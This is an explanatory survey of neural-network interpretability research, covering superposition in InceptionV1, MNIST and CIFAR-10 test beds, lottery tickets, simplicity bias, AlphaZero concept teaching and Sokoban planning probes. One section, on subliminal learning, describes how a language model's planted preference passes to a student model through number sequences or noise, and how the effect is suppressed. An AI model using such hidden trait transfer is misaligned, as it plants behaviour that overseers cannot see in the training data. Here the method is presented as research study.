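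Superposition might also occur outside the neurons. In networks with residual connections, each layer adds its output to a running total. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers near full capacity compress extra features into this running total but not into the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that's right, a network can have both readable neurons and superposition. Gao reports that in modern architectures such as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, more than 99 percent of last-layer neurons are also readable. The original InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so its neurons are a more direct test of the hypothesis.

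### Networks of different sizes

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. If size means the number of weights and only the width of the layers changes, the largest version has about 17 times as many neurons per layer as the smallest, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the square of their width.

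Superposition predicts that neurons in the smallest networks will combine the most unrelated things. Cammarata's account predicts that they will respond to broader categories, and he reports that they do. For example, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

The large networks provide little evidence because, as Linsefors points out, a network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition. The small ones are more informative, but their merging of different kinds of car isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues found that toy models with limited capacity sometimes merge features that tend to occur together. Vans and sports cars both have wheels and windows and appear on roads, so a single neuron for both is consistent with either account.

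Following individual neurons across the network sizes would test the disagreement more directly than judging whether each network as a whole is legible. Researchers could count, over several training runs, how often a neuron in a small network responds to two things with no common appearance or setting while a slightly larger network has a separate neuron for each. Superposition predicts many such cases, and Cammarata's account predicts few or none.

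### Ten neurons instead of 480

In the most extreme experiment, Cammarata made neurons scarcer by cutting layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 before training the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual connections around this layer, so all the information about the image that reaches later layers has to pass through those ten neurons.

Gao expected superposition to fill the ten neurons with unrelated features, but reports that all ten were interpretable. Each just responds to a broader range of features than the neurons it replaced. One responds to curves and rings and covers what ten separate curve detectors did before. Two others respond to different kinds of round shapes.

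Superposition doesn't obviously predict anything else here, because it works only when few features are present at once. One of the original curve detectors was active in 11 percent of cases. If all 480 features were that common, about 53 would be present at a typical position, and ten neurons can't represent 53 overlapping features separately. Ten broad, readable neurons are also compatible with the toy models, which represented only the most important features when features were common.

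A milder cut, to 240 or 120 neurons, might therefore be a harder test for Cammarata. More of the features could fit with tolerable interference, so superposition would be more useful to the network. Measuring the accuracy of each version would also help. If a network with ten neurons in this layer classifies images better than its ten descriptions seem to allow, the neurons carry information the descriptions leave out.

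Gao also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the neurons, and suggests that many of these features may be artifacts of the method. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, however, reports that in the original version of the same layer, an autoencoder mostly succeeded in separating a neuron that responds to two different curves into single-curve features. That neuron would also be a good test of Cammarata's theory. If it grew by recursive generalization, its training history should show how it got from one curve to the other.

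### Who decides that a neuron is clear?

The figure of 99 to 100 percent is a judgment by the person proposing the theory, and "easily interpretable" isn't a precise criterion. Cammarata has put the network online for people to browse, so others can check his descriptions. He warns that a similar estimate for a language model depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as "one thing". This matters for images too, since most people would accept "faces the camera" as one thing but might disagree about a neuron for yellow flowers, round objects and broccoli.

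In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up study of a language model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also test whether another model can predict when a neuron will activate from a written description of it. That's a better standard than whether the description sounds right, and it would be straightforward to apply to the retrained image classifiers.

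The experiments on people appear to contradict Cammarata. Zimmermann and colleagues found newer models, including ConvNeXt, no easier to interpret than the original InceptionV1. Cammarata, by contrast, answered a question about future architectures by saying that better models are generally easier to interpret, according to Gao. The two lines of work differ in several ways:

| | Cammarata | Two-choice experiments |
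|---|---|---|
| Networks | Improved InceptionV1, ConvNeXt and others | Original InceptionV1, ConvNeXt and others |
| Result | Share of clear neurons in the last layer | Average over a model's units |
| Material | New visualizations, both extremes of activation, circuits | Images that activate the unit strongly or weakly |
| Task | Describe the neuron | Choose which of two photographs excites it |
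| Judges | A specialist, with help from AI agents | Mostly crowd workers |

ConvNeXt appears in both columns, so differences between networks can't fully explain the disagreement. The different layers could explain part of it, because InceptionV1's clearest neurons are in its early layers and could raise its average even if the neurons in its last layer are hard to interpret. Nobody has run the two-choice task on the improved InceptionV1.

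The tasks also test different things. If a neuron detects V shapes, a participant might see a fox, a flame and a car and not notice the shape they share. Zimmermann and colleagues' automated score has the same weakness, because it depends on how similar the images look overall. Cammarata's approach can find the shared shape. But a neuron that takes a specialist and a team of AI agents to explain isn't easy to interpret in the sense the experiments measured.

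Running the two-choice task on the last layers of both versions of InceptionV1 would address most of this. Testing 1,024 neurons would cost about $3,700 per network at the price per unit that Zimmermann and colleagues estimated. The test should include photographs with medium activations, on which people did much worse in the earlier experiments. If people did no better on the new network than on the old one, the 99 percent figure would mean that an expert can describe the new network's neurons, but not that most people can predict them.

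### Reactions to the essay

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Specialists were more divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, gives three critical responses:

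- Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture of interpretability much. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

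"Hunch" seems too harsh a word for the work on InceptionV1, which includes retrained networks and a specific prediction of superposition that appears to have failed. The word better fits the step from InceptionV1 to neural networks in general. Potts's other point is harder to answer, because a neuron with ten related meanings can make a circuit as hard to read as a neuron with ten unrelated meanings.

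Hilton's estimate doesn't contradict Cammarata's percentages because they measure different things. Someone could label every part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together.

Cammarata replied that some people have taken his claims too far, and that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution. He also said that it's still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. This concedes a lot in the dispute over vision models, because superposition is a claim about combinations. Even if every neuron in a network had a readable description, the network could still represent further features in the patterns of activity across neurons.

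## MNIST and CIFAR-10 as small test beds

Several of the tests that could settle the dispute over InceptionV1 involve training the same network many times, from different random weights or at different sizes. This takes a lot of compute on ImageNet, but almost none on MNIST's handwritten digits and fairly little on CIFAR-10's small photographs. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about larger networks from these datasets.

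### Cheap enough to repeat

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70,000 | 60,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 (at 224×224) |
| Total size, uncompressed | 55 MB | 184 MB | about 200 GB |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both fit easily in the memory of one graphics processor. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay on choosing AI safety research projects, comes with code that trains 256 MNIST networks at once, each for ten passes through the data, in 15 seconds on a single processor. Within a few minutes, a researcher can edit the training images, retrain with a hundred random seeds, and see how much of a result is due to chance.

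The networks are small too. A fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 270,000 weights, compared with InceptionV1's 6.8 million. Every neuron in a fully connected network receives every value from the layer before it, so each first-layer neuron has 784 weights, one per pixel, which researchers can display as a 28×28 image.

The symmetries of these images are easy to state. Moving a 3 by two pixels or mirroring a truck doesn't change the label, but a mirrored 3 isn't a digit, and a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Researchers can add shifted or rotated copies to the training data and see how the weights change.

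### Pen strokes in the weights

ReLU makes weights hard to read, because the set of neurons it switches off varies from image to image. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, therefore studied a layer that has no ReLU. A bilinear layer applies two linear maps to the same input and multiplies the results, neuron by neuron. If neuron *a* has weights *w*ₐ in the first map and *v*ₐ in the second, its activation on image *x* is (*w*ₐ·*x*)(*v*ₐ·*x*). The score for one digit is a weighted sum of these activations:

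score = Σₐ *u*ₐ(*w*ₐ·*x*)(*v*ₐ·*x*) = Σᵢⱼ *Q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *u*ₐ is the weight from neuron *a* to the digit. Multiplying out the products gives the second form, in which every pair of pixels has one coefficient. For each digit, these coefficients make up an interaction matrix *Q*. The order of two pixels doesn't affect their product, so *Q*ᵢⱼ and *Q*ⱼᵢ can both be replaced by their average, which makes the matrix symmetric.

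A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. Writing *e*ₖ for the eigenvectors and λₖ for the eigenvalues, the score becomes

score = Σₖ λₖ(*e*ₖ·*x*)²

Each term compares the image with one pattern, squares the result, and counts it for or against the digit depending on the sign of λₖ. The patterns don't interact, so a person can look at them one at a time.

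Two pixels and one neuron are enough to check this by hand. Let *w* = (3, 1), *v* = (1, 3) and *u* = 1. If both pixels are white, the score is 4 × 4 = 16. If only one is white, the score is 3 × 1 = 3. The matrix, before and after averaging, is

```
3  9        3  5
1  3        5  3
```

The eigenvectors of the second matrix are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 8, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −2. For two white pixels, the first contributes 8 × 2 = 16 and the second contributes 0. For one white pixel, they contribute 8 × 0.5 = 4 and −2 × 0.5 = −1, which gives 3 again. So this neuron's score is high when both pixels are bright, and the second pattern subtracts a little when they differ. Dropping the second pattern would leave the score for two white pixels at 16 and raise the score for one only from 3 to 4.

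Pearce and colleagues' MNIST network first passes the pixels through another linear map, so the eigenvectors they computed had 512 entries. They used that map to turn the eigenvectors back into pictures. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns show the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two show the bottom part. The negative patterns are harder to interpret, but one shows an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent.

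The most important patterns were also similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. When the researchers trained the network on digits shifted by up to seven pixels, it learned copies of the same pattern in several places, as expected if it had to recognize a stroke wherever it appeared.

The pictures also help find mistakes. Networks trained without any safeguard against overfitting had patterns that focused on isolated pixels near the edges of the image. Adding random noise to the training images mostly removed these and made the patterns look more like digits. From the overfitted patterns, the researchers built masks by hand that caused misclassifications by altering only outer pixels that are active in less than 1 percent of images. This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers used the weights to predict a failure and then produced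 it.

The method depends on knowing which outputs to explain. In a network with one bilinear layer, these are the ten digits. The middle layers of deeper networks have no such list, so for language models Pearce and colleagues had to get one from sparse autoencoders, which brings back the problems of learned dictionaries. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, while a network's features may not be, so an eigenvector may not have a single meaning.

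### A hidden labeling rule

Researchers who explain an ordinary network have no known answer to check their explanation against. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, who also led the study of planted triggers in ImageNet networks, published a challenge with a known answer. He trained a convolutional network to sort MNIST digits into two classes according to a secret rule and asked others to work out the rule. He gave them the network and the images but not the labels. He also told them that the rule was simple and that the network was right on 95.58 percent of test images, and gave them one picture of a 1 as a clue.

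Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, whose solution Pearce and colleagues later revisited, started with the 200 neurons of the last hidden layer. They plotted the layer's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, and the images formed a V. The network put images near the corner of the V in one class and images along both arms in the other. Feature visualization then showed two main groups of neurons, one excited by a shape like a 1 and one by its negative. The clue picture lay at the far end of one arm, and its inverse lay in the direction of the other arm.

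This suggested a rule based on *x*·(*t* − 0.5), where *t* is the clue picture and *x* is the image being classified. With four pixels and *t* = (1, 1, 0, 0), the image (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 1, its inverse (0, 0, 1, 1) scores −1, and (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0. The secret rule puts both ends of this scale in one class and the middle in the other. With suitable cutoffs, the proposed rule agreed with the network on 96.2 percent of images. The network makes mistakes on more than 4 percent of images, so a simple rule could hardly agree with it much more closely.

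Agreement with the outputs doesn't show that the network works this way inside, so they also tested the neurons. They sorted the neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its inverse and 121 that do nothing. Setting neurons to zero was a bad test because the resting contribution of the inverse detectors was not zero, and removing it pushed almost every image into the same class. They instead set each neuron to its lowest value on the dataset. Without the inverse detectors, the network did no better than chance on images that resemble the inverse and about as well as before on the others. Removing the detectors for the 1 had the opposite effect.

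In the most demanding test, called causal scrubbing, they replaced every neuron's activation with its activation on a different image, chosen so that their explanation predicted no change. For example, a detector for the 1 that should be inactive got its value from another image where it should also be inactive, and the 121 useless neurons got values from random images. With all these replacements made at once, the network still gave the same label 93 to 94 percent of the time, and Casper confirmed the rule.

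Pearce and colleagues then trained a bilinear network on the same task and read the rule from its weights, without using any images. The matrix for the difference between the two classes had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the target digit. One pattern is enough because the network squares the match, so a strong match with either the target or its inverse gives a high score. The result shows that changing the architecture can make this kind of rule easy to see. It doesn't solve the original problem, since the method doesn't work on Casper's original network, and the researchers already knew the rule when they looked at the picture.

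### Lottery tickets

Researchers have long been able to remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But the small network that remained was usually hard to train from the start. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that large networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own if they keep their original starting weights. They call these subnetworks winning tickets and find them as follows:

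1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20 percent of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values, and repeat from step 2.

The MNIST experiment used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights. After about seven rounds of pruning, 21 percent of the weights were left, and the smaller network reached its lowest error on held-out images 38 percent sooner than the full network. After about 15 rounds, fewer than 10,000 weights (3.6 percent) were left, and the network still did as well as the original.

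Frankle and Carbin tested whether the connections alone explained this by keeping them and drawing new random starting weights. With 21 percent of the weights left, these reinitialized networks took 2.5 times as long as the tickets to reach their lowest error and were half a percentage point less accurate, so the starting values mattered. Frankle and Carbin averaged results over five tickets and fifteen reinitialized networks at each level of pruning, which would have taken a great deal of compute on a large dataset. Three small convolutional networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

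The original claim didn't hold for larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared tickets with subnetworks of the same size with randomly chosen connections. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost compared with the full network.

| Network | Dataset | Ticket | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
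| LeNet | MNIST | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-20, low learning rate | CIFAR-10 | −0.2 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-20, standard training | CIFAR-10 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 2.4 | 2.9 |

On ImageNet, a ticket was hardly better than a random choice. To find out why, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting network on the same images in different orders and then averaged their weights. For the MNIST network, the average worked almost as well as the copies. For all the larger networks, it was no better than guessing, so the order of the images had led the copies to incompatible solutions. But when the copies were made after 3 percent of training for ResNet-20 or 20 percent for ResNet-50, their average worked well.

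This suggested resetting the weights to their values at that later point instead of at the start. With this change, tickets matched the full networks on ImageNet too. The small-scale finding that a sparse subnetwork can match the full network therefore held for larger networks, although there the subnetwork appears early in training rather than being present from the start, as it is in the MNIST network.

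### Averaging two networks

The copies in that experiment started from the same weights. Two networks that start from different weights have an additional problem, which is that their neurons come in a different order. Suppose network A computes ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂), with its first neuron reading *x*₁ and its second reading *x*₂. Network B computes the same thing with the neurons swapped:

| | Neuron 1, input weights | Neuron 2, input weights | Output weights |
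|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −1, 1 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0 |

The average always outputs 0, although A and B are equally good. If we swap B's neurons back before averaging, A and B become identical, and their average is the same network.

Real networks have far too many possible orders to try. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 for a network with three layers of 512 neurons. They developed three ways to find a good one, for example by pairing neurons that respond to the same images, or neurons with similar weights. They judged the result by the loss barrier, which measures how much the error rises on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

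barrier = max over λ of *L*((1 − λ)*A* + λ*B*) − ½(*L*(*A*) + *L*(*B*))

*L* is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, and λ runs from 0 to 1. After reordering, the barrier was zero for networks trained on MNIST and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Narrower networks still had a barrier. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67 percent. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet networks were too narrow for such varied data.

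If two networks can be averaged once their neurons are in the same order, they probably have similar neurons in similar roles, which would support universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features. This evidence is more systematic than comparing curve detectors by eye because it covers every neuron at once, but it is less specific because a low barrier doesn't show what any neuron detects. The evidence is strongest for wide networks on easy data, where each network has room for most of the useful features, so it's unclear how far it supports universality elsewhere.

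Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, used neuron order to explain why a winning ticket fails with new starting weights. A ticket specifies which connections to keep, but in a network with different starting weights, the neuron that needs those connections may be elsewhere in the layer. They trained two full networks, worked out which neurons corresponded, and rearranged the ticket to fit the second network. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with larger gains when fewer weights were left. The rearranged tickets still needed weights from early in training rather than from the start. The procedure saves no computation because it requires training both full networks first, but it helps explain Frankle and Carbin's control experiment, where part of the damage from the new random weights came from losing the match between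 connections and neurons.

### A digit above a truck

Small images are also easy to combine. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed MNIST digits above CIFAR-10 photographs. Every image in one class had a 0 above a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, so the experiment could show which half a network uses.

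To test this, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, which might come from either class. Replacing the digits reduced all four architectures they tested, including InceptionV1, to guessing. When they replaced the vehicle photographs instead, accuracy didn't change and even the distribution of logits stayed almost the same, so the networks weren't using the vehicles even as weak supporting evidence. Yet InceptionV1 reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it was trained on the vehicles alone.

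Shah and colleagues call this preference *simplicity bias*. The stacked images don't quite establish it, because the digits were also the more reliable cue (100 percent accurate, compared with about 95), so a network that preferred the most accurate cue would behave the same way. Artificial data helped separate the two explanations. A single threshold on one input separated the classes with only 95 percent accuracy. In the other inputs, the two classes alternated in seven bands, a pattern that is harder to learn but completely reliable. Fully connected networks used only the simple input and got about 95 percent right, although they reached 100 percent when the researchers removed that input.

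*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports the same result with ten classes, where each digit always appeared with its own kind of photograph. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) uses similar images to test a training penalty meant to make networks use the photographs as well as the digits. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples helped.

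A network can completely ignore a cue that it could easily have learned, which is important for interpretability. Once it can classify every training image by its digit, there are few errors left from which it could learn about trucks. This could help explain why ImageNet networks follow texture, if texture is the simpler cue. But ordinary photographs rarely contain a cue as clean as a printed digit. When the simple cue often fails, as it does in most real data, a network is more likely to learn other cues too. Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests on photographs found networks that relied on several cues at once.

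### Learning digits from noise

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference to another model through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. A model that had been made to prefer a certain animal generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. To test whether the effect was specific to language models, they built a version with MNIST.

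Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this version with 100 random seeds. The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones that mean nothing:

1. Make two copies of a network with random weights, a teacher and a student.
2. Train the teacher to classify digits with its ten digit outputs, ignoring the three extra ones.
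3. Show both copies images of random noise, and train the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs.
4. Test the student on real digits.

The student trained on no digit images, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs. It still classified 55 percent of test digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 percent. Guessing would give about 10 percent.

A network with one hidden neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose the neuron's value is *wx*, and the digit output and the extra output both equal it. The teacher and student both start with *w* = 1, and training on digits moves the teacher to *w* = 1.5. To match the teacher's extra output, the student also has to move to *w* = 1.5, which corrects its digit output as well. A student with different starting weights might instead have an extra output of −*wx*. It could match the teacher only by moving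 to *w* = −1.5, which would give its digit output the wrong sign.

Real networks behave as this example suggests. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16 percent, compared with 9.52 percent for students with different starting weights. Training only the hidden layer worked almost as well as training everything, at 73.11 percent. Training only the weights that lead to the extra outputs left the student at 8.37 percent, the same as with no training.

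At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which the student's weights moved with the direction that would most improve its digit classification. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but two random directions in a space of 270,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative. The similarity was also positive in 78 percent of steps. When they subtracted this small component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14 percent, so the alignment was what caused the student to learn digit classification.

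Subliminal learning occurs in both language models and MNIST classifiers. Li, Ying and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion weights on number sequences from a copy that favored cats. The trained model named the cat as its favorite animal 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent after training on numbers from an unbiased copy. It is less clear whether the cause is the same in both kinds of network. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to steering vectors, which are fixed directions added to a model's activations. Training only the biases is the closest equivalent in the MNIST network, and it left the student near 10 percent accuracy.

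Li, Ying and colleagues propose a single explanation, that varied inputs such as noise expose more of what the teacher has learned than structured inputs do. As this predicts, real digits worked less well than noise for the MNIST students, and medical questions worked less well than random numbers for the language model (34.3 percent compared with 90.8 percent). This is suggestive, but number sequences and medical answers differ in many other ways. For now, the MNIST experiment is good evidence that subliminal learning doesn't require language, but weaker evidence about how it works in language models.

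### Should good ideas work on MNIST?

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, whose author also worked on the subliminal learning study, recommends that researchers drop any new machine learning idea that can't be applied to MNIST or fails there. The essay argues that future AI systems may differ a lot from today's language models, so a method that relies on incidental features of those models may stop working. A method that works on everything from a tiny digit classifier to a large language model is less likely to rely on such features. Success on MNIST isn't sufficient, and the essay asks anyone who presents an MNIST result to explain how the method would apply to real systems.

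An experiment from the essay on unlearning, which means making a model lose some of its knowledge, shows how well a small test bed can work. Researchers trained an MNIST network further until its outputs were almost the same as those of a second network that had only ever learned 0 and 1. They then taught both networks the digits from 2 to 9. The first network learned them much more easily, so its weights had still held the knowledge, although its outputs gave almost no sign of it. The team's remedy was to train a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the first network's outputs. Experiments on language models later gave essentially the same results. The remedy also fits the MNIST version of subliminal learning, in which a student whose starting weights differed from the teacher's didn't pick up knowledge that the teacher's outputs didn't show.

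The essay nevertheless calls its own assumption false. A good learner exploits the structure of its data, and language has structure that MNIST lacks, since it consists of discrete symbols and is extremely varied and abundant. An excellent method that exploits this structure may have no MNIST version. Some properties that matter for safety, such as a model's ability to report on its own states or to do AI research, appear only in large systems. Researchers can also ask a language model questions, a useful tool they would lose by working with digits. Finally, understanding a particular language model requires studying that model.

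A commenter on the essay objects that MNIST is too easy. Logistic regression, which uses one weighted sum of the pixels per digit and no hidden neurons, already classifies most digits correctly, so a network trained on MNIST may not need to compute anything interesting. The commenter expects MNIST to mislead researchers, because many good ideas work only on harder tasks and many bad ones work only on very easy datasets, including CIFAR-10. MNIST also saves less computing time than it seems to, since modern processors spend most of their time on overhead when networks are this small. The commenter suggests Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, or Tiny-ImageNet, and says that even full ImageNet is now manageable.

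The lottery ticket results support this objection. The original claim held on MNIST and failed on ImageNet, but the table above shows that it also failed on CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-20 with standard training. Frankle and Carbin had themselves noticed that deeper networks gave them winning tickets only with a lower or gradually increasing learning rate. A slightly harder test than MNIST was enough to reveal the problem, without experiments on ImageNet.

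The essay's author also once used MNIST to argue against reverse-engineering networks. The author argued that a small network might predict accurately without containing any algorithm that a person would find satisfying, thought the same could be true of language models, and never took up this line of research. The claim about small networks has some support. Pearce and colleagues did find readable patterns in an MNIST network, but patterns like "add points for a horizontal stroke here" are closer to a list of templates than to an algorithm. Casper's network did contain a clear rule, but it was one Casper had put there.

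The second half is much weaker because it assumes that what is true of a digit classifier is also true of a language model, and the essay gives good reasons not to assume this. InceptionV1 already has more to find than an MNIST network, including curve detectors built in stages and mirrored pathways for dogs' heads. If an easy task needs no intermediate steps, failing to find any in a network trained on it is weak evidence that networks trained on harder tasks lack them.

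In Kitkana and Arora's experiments, using MNIST to screen methods would have ruled out one that works elsewhere. The method, liminal training, penalizes the student for moving away from the original model, with a penalty that starts strong and fades to zero. An earlier study had found that it suppresses subliminal learning in small language models, but on MNIST it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55 to 49 percent. The penalty slowed the learning early on, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. The method may be fragile and fail in larger language models too, or subliminal learning may work differently in the two kinds of network. Testing the method on larger language models would help decide between these explanations, and more MNIST experiments probably wouldn't.

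## Game-playing, biological and other non-language models

People can easily say what an image of a digit or a photograph shows, which helps them name what a neuron responds to. This is harder with a chess position, a stretch of DNA or a row of a spreadsheet. Chess players and biologists have words for some patterns in their fields, but a network may rely on patterns that nobody has named. Researchers therefore depend more on checks from outside the network, such as whether an agent's next moves match the plan they read from its activations, or whether biologists have already measured the quantity that a feature seems to track.

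### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its activations. Researchers can also tie each feature in a newer chess model, Maia-3, to a square of the board. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that many of these features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and are most active on the squares involved.

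An ImageNet classifier learns from labels that people wrote, so it has little chance to learn anything about dogs that people don't know. AlphaZero plays better than any person and may have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to top players.

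Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The method compares the line of play it prefers with lines it considered and rejected. It looks for a vector *v*, made up mostly of zeros, such that

*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ

at each step *t*, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are a layer's activations along the preferred and rejected lines. For example, if the activations are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) on the rejected one, the vector (0, 1, 0) qualifies because 5 is more than 3. Nobody has to say in advance what the concept is.

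Many of these vectors fit only one position or describe something players already know, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each vector, they first found other positions that fit it and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the final version's moves in some of them. They kept the vector only if this training helped the weaker version in the remaining positions, a test that removed 97.6 percent of the vectors. Then they dropped another 27.1 percent because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

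Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

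Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The gain is still statistically significant with the larger figure.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

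A puzzle counted as "solved" if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the players got better at predicting AlphaZero. It's less clear that they learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves, although the researchers think players this strong already do. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, randomly chosen positions helped much less than concept puzzles, but they didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters. They also admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so the players may have learned something that hasn't been named yet.

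Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found another sign that human concepts don't fully describe what a model computes. In a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts people don't have, or they may store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

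### Changing an agent's plan

Unlike classification, in which a model gives a single answer, the puzzle game Sokoban requires planning. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. The agent is a convolutional network with a memory and has no built-in model of how moves change the board. Such agents solve more puzzles when they have extra time before the first move, which looks like planning but could come from something else they learned.

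The network's activations keep the layout of the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. For each, the prediction can also be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate while the agent waited.

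To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers wrote to the same activations. A probe has one vector *w* for each possible answer, and adding it to the activations *g* at a square,

*g* → *g* + *w*,

should make the network represent that answer there. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on that route and one direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, in percent.

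| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

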